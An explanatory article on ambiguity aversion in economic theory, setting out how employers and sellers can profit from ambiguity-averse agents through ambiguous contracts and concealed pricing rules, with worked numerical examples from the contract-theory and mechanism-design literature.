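# Exploiting ambiguity-averse agents through ambiguous contracts, mechanisms and persuasion

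## What is ambiguity aversion, and why can it be exploited?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds. Economists distinguish ambiguity from risk. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because the outcome is uncertain but anyone can work out the probabilities. A manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, and gets a different number from each, faces ambiguity, because the probability itself is in doubt. Many people will give up money to avoid ambiguity.

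Since the early 2010s, some economic theorists have studied what happens when one party to a deal knows that the other dislikes ambiguity and deliberately leaves the terms unclear. In these models, employers, sellers and people with information to pass on can earn more from unclear terms than from the best clear ones, while keeping every promise they make.

### Ellsberg's urns

The modern study of ambiguity starts with Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which described choices from which an observer cannot infer any probabilities. One example uses two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the proportions in urn B are unknown. A person wins 100 dollars by betting on a colour and drawing a ball of that colour from one of the urns. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from urn A for either bet.

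If such a person had a single prior that gave a red ball from urn B probability p, preferring urn A for the bet on red would imply p < 1/2. Preferring urn A for the bet on black would imply 1 − p < 1/2, or p > 1/2, which contradicts the first inequality. Risk aversion cannot explain the choices either, because every bet pays 100 dollars or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money wants the better chance of winning.

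These choices therefore conflict with the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply that a rational person is a Bayesian agent, someone who acts as if on a single prior and maximises expected payoff. Ellsberg found the behaviour of people who departed from the axioms deliberate and orderly. He described them as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates implied. Whether it is rational to choose this way remains in dispute.

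### The maxmin rule

The best-known formal account comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Their explanation of the urns is that the person has too little information about urn B to settle on one prior, and so treats a whole set of priors as possible. A maxmin agent values an option f at

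V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }

where C is the set of priors, u measures how much the agent likes each outcome, and E_P is the expected value under the prior P. The agent works out the expected payoff of f under every prior in C, keeps the lowest figure, and then picks the option whose lowest figure is highest.

Suppose someone thinks that urn B holds between 30 and 70 red balls, and payoffs are counted in dollars. The bet on red from urn B is worth 100 × 0.3 = 30, because its worst case is 30 red balls. The bet on black is also worth 30, because its worst case is 70 red balls. Either bet on urn A is worth 50, so the rule reproduces the usual preference for urn A.

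Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which patterns of preference the rule captures. Most of their axioms are standard, and the two that matter most are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that an agent who prefers f to g still does so when both are mixed with the same sure prize. Savage's theory and its relatives require the preference to hold when both are mixed with any third option. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. This allows for hedging, in which one bet does well where the other does badly.

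A designer can exploit the valuations above. The agent values the bets on red and black at 30 each, or 60 in total, but together the two bets pay 100 for certain. The sum is below 100 because the agent values each bet at its own worst case, which is 30 red balls for the bet on red and 70 for the bet on black, and these cannot both be true of the same urn. By contrast, a Bayesian agent's two valuations, 100p and 100(1 − p), always add up to 100.

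### Degrees of aversion, and the pull of the status quo

A maxmin agent looks extreme, since it gives no weight to anything except the worst prior. There is a way to soften that reading: a person with a narrow set C may simply have left out the priors that they find far-fetched. But then C describes beliefs and temperament at the same time, and an economist who sees a larger set cannot tell whether the agent knows less or worries more. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separated the two. Their agent values an option at

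V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

Here π is one of the probability distributions that might be right, and μ is the agent's credence in each. The agent computes the expected payoff under each π, applies the function φ to it, and averages the results, weighted by μ. If φ is a straight line, the two layers of probability reduce to one and the agent is Bayesian. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as payoffs rise, bad cases weigh more than good ones and the agent is ambiguity averse.

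In an earlier draft, Klibanoff and colleagues (2003) singled out the form φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), in which α measures the strength of ambiguity aversion. Suppose that urn B holds either 30 or 70 red balls and that the agent finds both equally likely. With this function, the bet on red is worth as much as a sure 48 dollars when α = 0.01, about 37 dollars when α = 0.1, and just under 31 dollars when α = 1. A Bayesian agent with the same beliefs would value the bet at 50 dollars, and a maxmin agent would value it at 30. The maxmin rule is the limit of the smooth model as ambiguity aversion grows without bound. The original derivation of the smooth model relied on preferences over bets on which distribution is the right one, which are hard to observe. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the same formula from preferences over ordinary acts.

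Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, introduced a different kind of caution. It drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options and assumes inertia instead: the agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers. A Bewley agent prefers one option to another only if the option is better under every prior in its set. If the agent believes that urn B holds between 30 and 70 red balls, it will buy the bet on red only for less than 30 dollars, but if it already owns the bet, it will sell only for more than 70. Between those prices it does not trade. A maxmin agent that owned the bet would sell at 40, because it values the bet at 30 whether or not it owns it.

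### Designers, incentive constraints and surplus

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who will respond to them in their own interest. The designer, who writes the rules, may be an employer drafting a contract (contract theory calls her the principal), a seller with an object to sell, or a sender who decides what information to release. The agent is the worker, buyer or listener who responds to the rules.

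The agent always knows something that the designer cannot observe. A buyer, for example, knows what the object is worth to him, and economists call this private information his type. Similarly, an employer sees the result of a worker's job but not how he did it. The designer therefore cannot order the behaviour she wants. She has to make the intended choice at least as good for the agent as any other (the incentive constraint) and at least as good as walking away.

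Surplus is the total gain from a deal. If a painting is worth 400 dollars to a buyer and nothing to its owner, a sale creates a surplus of 400 dollars, which the price divides between them. An owner who knew the buyer's valuation would charge 400 dollars and keep the whole surplus. If she doesn't know it, and also wants to sell to people who value the painting less, the buyer may pretend to be one of them to get a lower price. To prevent this, she must leave him some of the surplus. The share kept by the agent (here, the buyer) therefore depends on how tempting his other choices are, such as pretending to value the painting less. Anything that makes those choices less tempting lets the designer (here, the owner) take more.

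A designer commits by binding herself to terms before the agent chooses, and she usually announces those terms too. *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2012) separates the two steps. The seller fixes one exact rule, perhaps by depositing it with a disinterested third party, but tells the buyer only that it belongs to a certain list. She may not enforce a rule outside the list, so what she tells the buyer is vague but true.

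### How an unclear offer changes the choice

Facing such a list, a maxmin agent judges each possible choice by the version that is worst for that choice. Write U(a, t) for the agent's expected payoff from choice a under version t. The incentive constraint for the wanted choice w against some other choice a becomes

min over t of U(w, t) ≥ min over t of U(a, t)

and each side has its own minimum. Adding a version to the list can lower the right-hand side but never raise it. If the new version leaves the payoff of w alone, the left-hand side stays where it was and the constraint gets easier to satisfy. The designer has made the alternatives less attractive without paying any more for the choice she wants.

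Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, give a small example in which this changes what an agent can be induced to do at all. A client can observe two kinds of success, which may be labelled left and right. The worker can do a left job, which costs him 1 and always ends in left success, or a right job, which costs him 1 and always ends in right success. He can also do a mixed job, which costs him 3 and ends in one or the other with equal chance, or he can do nothing. The client wants the mixed job. (With the payoffs in this example she would have no good reason to want it. The example isolates what ambiguity can make a worker do.)

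No clear contract will get her the mixed job. If a contract pays x for left success and y for right success, the left job earns the worker x − 1, the right job y − 1, and the mixed job (x + y)/2 − 3. The mixed job earns 2 less than the average of the other two, so at least one of those is always better for the worker.

Now suppose the client seals one of two versions: 6 for left success and nothing for right, or 6 for right success and nothing for left. The left job earns 5 under the first version and −1 under the second, and the right job does the reverse, so a maxmin worker values each at −1. The mixed job earns 6/2 − 3 = 0 under both versions, the same as doing nothing, so a few cents more will make him choose it even though it costs him the most. This works only if he cannot commit to choosing between the left and right jobs by a coin toss, which would earn him 2 under either version.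 He learns nothing between reading the offer and choosing, so the result does not depend on the disputed question of how a maxmin agent should update on new information.

This does not work on a Bayesian worker. He gives the left version some probability q and values the left job at 6q − 1 and the right job at 6(1 − q) − 1. Whatever q is, at least one of these is 2 or more, so he prefers that job to the mixed job, which is still worth 0. He has averaged the two versions into a single contract that pays 6q for left success and 6(1 − q) for right, and no single contract can induce the mixed job. More generally, when the agent's payoff is linear in payments, as it is for a risk-neutral worker, a list of versions plus one prior over the list amounts to one clear contract, which the client could have offered in the first place. Di Tillio and colleagues make the same point about selling, where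 a seller gains nothing by concealing the rule from a buyer who maximises expected utility.

A worker with smooth preferences falls between these two. If he finds the versions equally likely and has the exponential φ given earlier, he prefers the left job when α is below about 0.68 and the mixed job when α is above that. So the trick can also work on a worker who considers more than the worst case, though with these payments he must be strongly averse to ambiguity. Di Tillio and colleagues likewise report that their main insight holds when the buyer has smooth preferences.

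### Why the threat has to be credible

A list of versions works on the agent only if each version could really be the sealed one. Suppose the versions in the example instead pay 6 for left success or 10 for right success. If the worker does the mixed job, the client pays 3 on average under the first version and 5 under the second, so she will seal the first. A worker who considers her interests will see this and rule out the second. He then faces a plain contract that pays 6 for left success, so he does the left job and the scheme fails.

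To avoid this, theorists require the designer to earn the same under every version when the agent makes the intended choice. This is the equal-payoff condition. Di Tillio and colleagues call it consistency and treat it as an equilibrium condition, because the agent should not believe in a version that the designer would never pick, given how the agent responds to that belief. In the two-version contract that pays 6 on either side, the mixed job costs the client 3 whichever version she sealed, so she has no reason to favour one.

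The condition also rules out profits that come from a worker's mistaken beliefs rather than from ambiguity aversion. Without it, a client could profit even from a Bayesian worker by listing one generous version and one stingy version, sealing the stingy one, and relying on the worker to be too hopeful.

For the same reason, the client must commit to a version before seeing the result. Otherwise she would always choose the one that pays nothing for that result, and a worker who foresaw this would turn down the job.

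In contract problems, the condition does not reduce what the designer can earn. Dütting and colleagues prove this by scaling down the more generous versions. For example, multiplying every payment in the 10-for-right version by 0.6 makes it pay 6, so both versions cost the client the same. Smaller payments cannot make an unwanted job more attractive, and the mixed job is still worth as much to the worker as it was under the cheaper version, so the worker's choice does not change. Dütting and colleagues note that in the selling problem the incentive constraints have a different structure, and the condition does restrict the designer.

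Equal payoffs show that the client might have sealed either version, but not that the worker should have no view about which. The theory assumes that an agent who knows only the list considers every probability distribution over it. The example still works under a slightly weaker assumption. Suppose the worker has seen some of the client's earlier contracts and puts the probability of the left version within a range. To him, the left job is worth 6 times the bottom of that range, minus 1, and the right job is worth 6 times the lowest probability he allows for the right version, minus 1. He does the mixed job only if neither value is above zero, so his range for the left version must extend from 1/6 or lower to 5/6 or higher.

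## How can an employer or client gain from an ambiguous contract?

The earlier example of the left and right jobs is what economists call a hidden-action problem, in which the client sees the result but not the work. In that example, ambiguity let the client induce a job she had no good reason to want. Dütting and colleagues also show when ambiguity makes the client richer, and by how much.

### The model

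The worker can choose among n jobs, which Dütting and colleagues call actions, and there are m possible outcomes. Job i costs him c_i and leads to outcome j with probability p_ij. Outcome j brings the client a reward r_j. Both sides know all these numbers. One job is to do nothing, which costs nothing and changes nothing, so the worker can always decline to work.

A clear contract lists payments t_1, ..., t_m, one for each outcome. The worker's payoff from job i is his expected payment minus his cost:

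U(i, t) = Σ_j p_ij t_j − c_i

The client gets the expected reward minus the same expected payment. Neither side minds risk, and payments cannot be negative, a condition known as limited liability. This condition forces the client to leave the worker some surplus. If she could charge him, she could sell him the whole venture for a fixed fee that captured all the gains, and he would then pick the best job for his own sake. Since she can only pay him, she has to make the intended job attractive by paying more for good results, and part of that money is his surplus.

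An ambiguous contract is a set of payment lists, or versions, and the worker is again a maxmin agent. Dütting and colleagues have in mind missing provisions, fine print too long to read, and phrases such as "due diligence" or "superior materials", rather than a literal menu of payment lists. The client, a court or chance may settle the meaning later.

### A worked example

One of their examples can be told as a story about a client who hires a salesman for two districts, north and south. A sale in either district is worth 2 to her. If he works both, he always makes exactly one sale, which is equally likely to be in the north or the south, and the effort costs him 3/4. If he works only the north, the effort costs him 1/4, and he makes a sale there half the time and no sale otherwise. Working only the south is the same with the districts swapped.

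Suppose a clear contract pays the salesman x for a northern sale and y for a southern one. On average, he earns (x + y)/2 − 3/4 from working both districts and x/2 − 1/4 from working the north alone, so he is willing to work both only if y is at least 1. By the same comparison with the south, x must also be at least 1. The client therefore pays 1 for any sale and keeps 1, and the salesman clears 1/4 after his costs. If she instead paid 1/2 for a northern sale and had him work only that district, she would keep 3/4 on average. The best clear contract therefore gives her 1.

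Now suppose she seals one of two versions of the contract. The north version pays 3/2 for a northern sale and nothing for a southern one, and the south version does the opposite.

| Job | Cost | Payoff under the north version | Payoff under the south version | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North alone | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| South alone | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
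| Both districts | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the salesman works only one district, whichever it is, he earns nothing under one of the two versions. If he works both, he earns 3/4 on average under either version, which just covers his cost. He is willing to do so because contract theory assumes that an indifferent agent does what the designer prefers. The client now keeps 2 − 3/4 = 5/4, which is the whole surplus, including the 1/4 that the salesman used to earn above his cost.

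Her gain depends on how wide a range of probabilities he considers. Let q be the lowest probability that he gives to either version, and let each version pay x for its sale. He then values the north alone at qx/2 − 1/4 and both districts at x/2 − 3/4, so she needs x to be at least 1/(1 − q). As long as q is 1/3 or less, 3/2 is enough and she keeps 5/4. Above that, her gain shrinks gradually. At q = 0.4 she has to pay 5/3 and keeps 7/6. At q = 1/2 he has a single prior, so she has to pay 2 and is back at 1. As before, a worker who can commit to a coin toss escapes this scheme, as he would any ambiguous contract.

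### Which jobs can an ambiguous contract induce?

A clear contract can induce a job only if no weighted mix of the other jobs gives every outcome the same probability as that job does, with less effort on average. Expected pay depends only on the outcome probabilities, so such a mix would earn the same expected pay for less effort, and at least one job in it would be better for the agent than the intended one. If no such mix exists, some clear contract can induce the job. In the earlier example, an equal mix of the left and right jobs ruled out the mixed job in this way.

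With an ambiguous contract, the client can get the worker to do the intended job unless a single easier job has exactly the same outcome probabilities. In that case, the worker would earn the same from both jobs under every version of the contract and would take the easier one. If another job has different probabilities, the intended job must make at least one outcome more likely, because probabilities sum to one. The client writes a version that pays only for that outcome, and pays enough to make the other job unattractive. She does this for each of the other jobs and sets the payments so that all the versions cost her the same. A mix of jobs no longer rules out the intended job, because each job in the mix is unattractive under at least one version.

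The client can gain a lot from this wider choice. Suppose a sale in either district is worth 21 to the client. Careful work in one district costs the salesman 10 and always produces a sale there. Careless work in one district costs him 8, produces a sale there with probability 0.9, and otherwise loses the client 200. Careful work across both districts costs him 11 and produces one sale, which is equally likely to be in either district.

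No clear contract can induce careful work in both districts, because the salesman can get the same result at a cost of 10 by mixing careful work in the north with careful work in the south. The client therefore has to pick one district and pay 20 for a sale there. At any lower payment x, the salesman would earn more from the careless job, which gives him 0.9x − 8, than from the careful job, which gives him x − 10. When she pays 20, she keeps 1 and he clears 10. If she instead offers an ambiguous contract, with one version that pays 22 for a northern sale and another that pays 22 for a southern sale, he works carefully in both districts and clears nothing, and she keeps 10.

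Ambiguity lowers the total surplus from 11 to 10, since he spends an extra 1 on a second district that adds no sales. The client uses it anyway because she gains 9, while he loses 10.

### Why each version can pay for a single result

All the versions so far pay for only one outcome, and Dütting and colleagues prove that a client never needs anything more complicated. If an ambiguous contract induces the intended job w at an expected payment of T, the client can replace it with a set of versions, one for each outcome j that w can produce. The version for j pays T/p_wj if j occurs and nothing otherwise, so each version still costs T on average.

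The last step is to check that no other job a has become more tempting. Some version t of the old contract kept the worker from choosing a. Under t, the ratio of a's expected pay to w's is a weighted average of the ratios p_aj/p_wj across the outcomes that w can produce, plus something extra if t also pays for outcomes that a can produce and w cannot. This average is at least as large as the smallest ratio, so the new version that pays only for the outcome with the smallest ratio gives a no more expected pay than t did. Job a is therefore at least as unattractive as before.

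There are at most m of these versions, one for each outcome. The client also needs at most one version to deter each of the other n − 1 jobs, so the smaller of m and n − 1 is enough. If the worker has only two possible jobs, such as working or not working, she needs only one version. The contract is then unambiguous, so she gains nothing from ambiguity. She can gain from it when he has several ways to do less or more than she wants.

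The same reasoning gives the price of the intended job. The client has to pay, on average,

T = max over cheaper jobs a of (c_w − c_a) / (1 − ρ_a)

where ρ_a is the smallest ratio p_aj/p_wj. In the first example each single-district job has a ratio of 0, because it never produces a sale in the other district, and it would take only 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 to deter it. Doing nothing takes 3/4 to deter, so T = 3/4. A clear contract costs more because one list of payments has to deter all the shortcuts at once.

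Two versions of the contract are enough when outcomes have a natural order and harder jobs make the higher outcomes relatively more likely. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. One version pays only for the best outcome the intended job can produce, which deters every easier job. The other pays only for the worst outcome it can produce, which deters every harder job. The two-district examples lack this property because a southern sale is no better a sign of hard work than a northern one.

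In one example, a client hires a salesman who can make a sale of 32, 33 or 34. Light work costs him 1 and brings a sale of 32 with probability 0.6, and otherwise none. Medium work costs 11 and brings 32 or 33 with equal chance. Heavy work costs 12 and brings 33 with probability 0.6 and 34 with probability 0.4. The best clear contract pays 30 for a sale of 34, which induces heavy work and leaves the client 21.4. Medium work creates slightly more surplus, but a clear contract that induces it leaves her only 21.25, because a reward for a sale of 33 tempts the salesman to work harder than she wants. If she instead uses an ambiguous contract with two versions, one paying 22 for a sale of exactly 32 and the other paying 22 for exactly 33, she gets medium work for its cost of 11 and keeps 21.5.

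Here the client gains only 0.1, and the second version serves only to stop the salesman from working harder than she wants. If she wants the most demanding job done, she has no harder job to deter, so one version is enough. When harder work reliably leads to better results, a client therefore cannot use ambiguity to get the most effort from a worker for less pay.

A contract that pays for a sale of 32 and nothing for a sale of 34 would look absurd, and fairness or regulation may require that pay never fall as results improve. Dütting and colleagues show that under that requirement the client needs only versions that pay a flat bonus for results at or above a threshold and nothing below it. In the example she seals either a bonus of 11 for any sale or a bonus of 22 for a sale of at least 33, and she still keeps 21.5. In the first two-district example the same requirement removes her gain,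 because two sales of equal worth must earn equal pay.

The threshold result is the part of the theory closest to contracts people sign. Dütting and colleagues compare it to a university where an assistant professor knows that a reasonable record brings promotion and an exemplary one brings a larger raise, but not where the thresholds lie or how large the raises are. They suggest that many real contracts fit this description but do not test this on actual contracts.

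### How large the gain can be

Dütting and colleagues measure the client's gain from ambiguity by dividing her payoff from her best ambiguous contract by her payoff from her best clear one. The largest such ratio, which they call the ambiguity gap, has no upper limit when some outcomes bring losses.

Suppose a client's venture will either gain or lose her r. A loss can come from fire or theft, so she hires a watchman. Guarding against both dangers costs him 20, and the venture then succeeds with probability 0.6 and suffers a fire or a theft with probability 0.2 each. If he neglects one danger, his cost is 10, and the venture succeeds with probability 0.5 and is lost to the neglected danger with probability 0.5. If he does not take the job, the venture does not start.

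The cheapest clear contract for careful watching pays the watchman 100 for the gain, which is 60 on average. It leaves the client 0.2r − 60, so she profits only if r is above 300. With the best ambiguous contract, she seals one of two versions, one paying 100 if there is a fire and the other paying 100 if there is a theft. A watchman who neglects fire never sees a theft, so he earns nothing under the theft version. If he neglects theft, he likewise earns nothing under the fire version. Careful watching earns him 20 on average under both, which covers its cost and leaves the client 0.2r − 20. If r is 200, she makes 20 with the ambiguous contract and nothing with a clear one, so the ratio of the two profits is infinite.

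The ratio is infinite more because its denominator is small than because the gain is large. For any r above 300, the ambiguous contract is worth exactly 40 more to her than the clear one. At r = 1,000, for example, it is worth 180 instead of 140.

If no outcome brings a loss, ambiguity can multiply the client's payoff by at most n − 1, where n is the number of actions open to the worker, including doing nothing. The proof uses contracts that pay the worker a fixed share of the reward, which ambiguity cannot improve. As the share rises, he moves up through at most n − 1 productive jobs. At each move, the client's payoff is at least the surplus that the move adds. These gains sum to the surplus of the best job, so at one of the moves she keeps at least 1/(n − 1) of that surplus. An ambiguous contract cannot bring her more than the full surplus, because the worker can always do nothing.

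Dütting and colleagues construct extreme cases that come as close to this limit as one likes. With four jobs, for example, one can choose the numbers so that the best result is worth 10,000 and the best job costs 9,997.02. A clear contract can then bring the client at most 1, while an ambiguous one brings her 2.97. One version of the ambiguous contract pays about 9,997 for that result. The other pays about ten billion if the work produces nothing, which happens one time in a million when the worker does the best job and always when he is idle. He works only because he is willing to give the second version no probability. If he gave it one chance in a million, he would value idleness at almost 10,000 and would not work.

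So although the limit of n − 1 is mathematically correct, it is a poor guide to how much a real client might gain. In the first example, which is more believable, the client's payoff rises by a quarter and the worker only has to consider probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3.

### When the worker gains too

The worker can also come out ahead, though he never does in the examples so far. Suppose a sale in either district is worth 9. Full effort costs the salesman 3 and brings a northern sale with probability 0.4 and a southern one with probability 0.4. Favouring one district costs him 0.6 and brings a sale there with probability 0.3 and in the other district with probability 0.1.

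A clear contract that induces full effort must pay 6 for every sale, or 4.8 on average, which leaves the client 2.4. She does better to let him favour the north, paying 2 for a northern sale, which just covers his cost, and keeping 3. An ambiguous contract could pay 8 for a northern sale in one version and 8 for a southern sale in the other. Full effort then earns him 3.2 on average, which is 0.2 more than his cost, and the client keeps 7.2 − 3.2 = 4.

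The worker gains because the job changes. The surplus rises from 3 to 4.2, and he gets some of it because the favoured-district job is harder to deter when it also has a small chance of a sale in the other district. If the client uses ambiguity to get the same job for less, as in the first example, the worker can only lose. Dütting and colleagues conclude that both sides can gain only when ambiguity changes which job the client wants.

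### Contracts with only a few versions

The smaller of m and n − 1 may still be large, and in some cases the client needs that many versions to get the job done at the lowest price. A contract with twenty precise readings is hard to write. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) studies a client who can use only k versions.

Suppose there are three districts. Covering all of them costs the salesman 1 and always brings one sale, equally likely to be in any of the three. Skipping one lowers his cost to 1/3, but then a third of the time there is no sale. If the client uses three versions of the contract, each paying 3 for a sale in a different district and nothing for a sale elsewhere, she gets full coverage for 1 on average, because whichever district he skips might be the only one that pays. If she can use only two versions, one of them has to deter him from skipping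 either of two districts. In the cheapest pair, one version pays 2 for a sale in the first or second district, and the other pays 4 for a sale in the third. Each costs her 4/3 on average. With one clear contract, she has to pay 2 for every sale.

In general, the client likewise divides the other jobs into k groups and finds, for each group, the cheapest clear contract that makes the intended job better for the agent than every job in that group. She then adds a flat payment to each of the cheaper contracts so that they all cost the same, which doesn't change how the jobs compare. The most expensive group sets the price of the intended job, so she looks for the division that makes that group as cheap as possible. In one of the paper's examples, the client gets 1 from a clear contract, 10/9 from an ambiguous contract with two versions, and 4/3 when the number of versions is unlimited.

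With n jobs and no outcome that brings a loss, k versions always secure her at least 1/(n − k) of what she could get without the limit. In some cases they secure no more than 1/(⌊(n − 2)/k⌋ + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With ten jobs, nine versions are always enough, but eight may secure her only half of that amount. Two versions always secure her at least an eighth, and in some cases no more than a fifth. These are worst cases, and if harder work reliably shows in better results, two versions are enough for her to lose nothing.

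The limit also makes the best contract hard to find. Without it, the client can compute her best ambiguous contract in time proportional to n²m. With it, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases, and computer scientists widely believe that none exists. When k is about a third of n, guaranteeing her more than three quarters of the best payoff is also NP-hard. The problem is easy again if k is 1, or if k falls short of n by a fixed amount.

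### Ambiguity that nobody designed

An older literature asks why many contracts are vague even when nobody planned to exploit the vagueness. *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Contractual Form* (Mukerji, 1998) studies the hold-up problem, in which one firm invests in something that is valuable only to a particular partner, such as a mould for that partner's parts. Once the firm has spent the money, the partner can demand a better price, and a firm that expects this invests too little. A detailed contract signed in advance might prevent the problem, yet firms often leave such contracts incomplete. Mukerji shows that ambiguity aversion can explain why.

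Ambiguity about the world, which neither party creates, can also hurt the party who writes the contract. In *Ambiguity aversion and cost-plus procurement contracts*, Mukerji considered a contractor whose effort lowers an uncertain production cost. The more ambiguous the contractor's beliefs, or the more he dislikes ambiguity, the weaker the incentives in the contract. The cost-plus contract is at the weak end, because it reimburses whatever the contractor spends and gives him little reason to save.

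*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) finds a similar effect in teams. Team members know the average output from each combination of efforts, but not how output varies around that average. If each member is paid a fixed amount plus a share of output, only the average matters to them. With any other kind of pay, such as a bonus above a threshold, the unknown variation matters too. This pushes ambiguity-averse members towards zero effort, the only point where output doesn't vary. The result assumes that output is zero if any one member does nothing.

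A client who writes a deliberately ambiguous contract can keep the pay for the intended job the same in every version and vary only the pay for shortcuts. Ambiguity about costs or output, however, also affects the intended job, so the client may have to pay more for it or accept less effort.

Contracts can also be left vague for reasons other than exploiting a worker's ambiguity aversion. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argued that when a court cannot verify some parts of a performance, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified even if the court could verify them. Their explanation does not require ambiguity aversion. Grant, Kline and Quiggin argue that two parties who may read a clause differently may give up some gains from sharing risk and sign a less complete contract to avoid disputes.

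A vague clause is therefore weak evidence that a client is exploiting her worker's ambiguity aversion. According to the theory, if a contract is designed for that purpose, a worker who does the intended job should earn about the same under every plausible reading, and a worker who takes any shortcut should do badly under at least one. If the diligent worker's pay depends heavily on how a court reads the clause, one of the other explanations fits better.

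## How can a seller gain by hiding the pricing rule?

A seller can hide how she sets the price, just as an employer can hide which results she will pay for. Di Tillio and colleagues studied the simplest case, with one seller, one object and one buyer who alone knows what the object is worth to him. The seller knows only how likely each value is. She wants to maximize revenue, and both she and the buyer are risk-neutral.

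A selling rule gives, for every value the buyer might report, a probability that he gets the object and a payment. The seller seals one rule and shows the buyer a list that contains it. After he reports a value, she opens the seal and applies the rule. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that asking for bids or other messages instead would not help her, because she can achieve the same result with a list under which the buyer does best to report his true value.

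### A worked example with three values

Suppose the object is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the buyer with equal chances, so the full surplus is 2 on average. The numbers are not from Di Tillio and colleagues' paper, but the two rules below follow from their formulas. With a single buyer, the best clear rule is a posted price of 2. The buyer accepts it with probability 2/3, so it earns 4/3 on average, while a price of 1 or 3 earns only 1.

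Now the seller seals one of these two rules.

| Reported value | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sale | Sale at 1 |
| 2 | Sale at 2 | Half a chance of the object, for a payment of 1 |
| 3 | Sale at 2.5 | Sale at 2.5 |

If the buyer reports honestly, the seller earns (0 + 2 + 2.5)/3 = 3/2 under rule A and (1 + 1 + 2.5)/3 = 3/2 under rule B. The equal-payoff condition therefore holds, and the buyer cannot rule out either rule. The next table gives the buyer's payoff from each possible report, first under rule A and then under rule B.

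| True value | Reports 1 | Reports 2 | Reports 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 0 | −1 or −0.5 | −1.5 or −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 0 | −0.5 or −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 or 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.5 |

A maxmin buyer judges each report by the lower of its two payoffs. If the object is worth 1 to him, reporting 1, 2 or 3 gives him 0, −1 or −1.5, so he reports 1. If it is worth 2, the payoffs are 0, 0 and −0.5, so honesty ties with reporting 1. If it is worth 3, they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so honesty ties with reporting 2. The seller could break both ties by lowering the payments by a cent or two. No honest buyer ends up below zero, so all are willing to take part.

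The seller gains 1/6 on average, all of it from the buyer who values the object at 3, whose surplus falls from 1 under the posted price to 0.5. The total surplus does not change. The posted price and rule A both fail to sell to the buyer with value 1. Rule B sells to that buyer but half the time fails to sell to the buyer with value 2, which loses the same surplus on average.

Rule B uses a half chance to meet the equal-payoff condition. A simpler list would have one rule that refuses anyone who reports 1 and another that refuses anyone who reports 2, with everyone else paying what they report. The first rule would earn 5/3 and the second only 4/3, so the buyer would know which one the seller had sealed. To make them equal, the seller would have to cut the top price in the first rule to 2, and then both would earn 4/3, no more than the posted price. With the half chance, she loses less revenue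 on buyers with value 2 and still makes a report of 2 unattractive enough.

The scheme fails against a Bayesian buyer. If he values the object at 3 and gives rule A any positive probability λ, his expected payoff from reporting 2 is 0.5 + 0.5λ, which is more than he would get by reporting truthfully. If he is certain of rule B, he reports 1 and gets a payoff of 2.

The two rules also work only if the buyer takes both extremes seriously. Suppose he thinks the probability of rule A lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A buyer with value 2 then expects to gain at least 0.1 by reporting 1, so the seller has to leave him that much. She can still get every buyer to report truthfully by charging 1.9 instead of 2, 0.9 for the half chance, and 2.35 to the buyer with the highest value, and she earns about 1.42 under either rule. With this pair of rules, her advantage over the posted price disappears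 once the buyer's range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.8.

### More values, more surplus

If the buyer can have N different values, the seller needs at most N − 1 rules. She loses money when buyers understate their value. For any understated value, the rule that gives a person reporting it the smallest chance of the object is the worst rule for every buyer whose true value is higher, so one rule is enough to deter all of them from that report. The highest value needs no rule of its own because reporting it is never an understatement. With only two values, there is one possible understatement and therefore one rule, so the seller gains nothing from ambiguity.

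With three or more possible values, the seller always gains by hiding the rule if her best clear rule would turn some buyers away, and she can gain even if it would serve everyone. Suppose the values are 1, 1.5 and 3, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The best posted price is 1, which everybody accepts, so it earns 1. The seller can earn 1.125 by listing two rules and hiding which one applies. The first rule refuses anyone who reports 1 and charges the others what they report. The second refuses anyone who reports 1.5 and charges 1 for a report of 1 and 2.5 for a report of 3.

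The same kind of list shows why the seller's share grows with the number of values. Under each rule, she refuses one reported value and charges everyone else the value they report, except that she adjusts the top price so that all the rules earn the same. Refusing value v, which has probability p, costs her pv. Because the rules must earn the same, none can earn more than the one with the costliest refusal, so her revenue is the full surplus minus the largest pv among the values below the top. When each value is unlikely, that loss is small. With ten equally likely values from 1 to 10, she gets 84% of the surplus, against 55% with the best posted price. With a hundred equally likely values from 1 to 100, she gets 98%, against 50%.

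If the buyer's value can be any number in a range and no single number has positive probability, the seller can take the full surplus. Her list has one rule for each possible value v. Under that rule, she refuses to sell to a buyer who reports exactly v and charges any other buyer the value he reports. Every rule gives her the full surplus because the refused report has probability zero. An honest buyer always gets zero. A buyer who understates his value might report the one refused under the sealed rule, so his worst case is also zero. The seller needs to know only the range of possible values, not how likely each one is.

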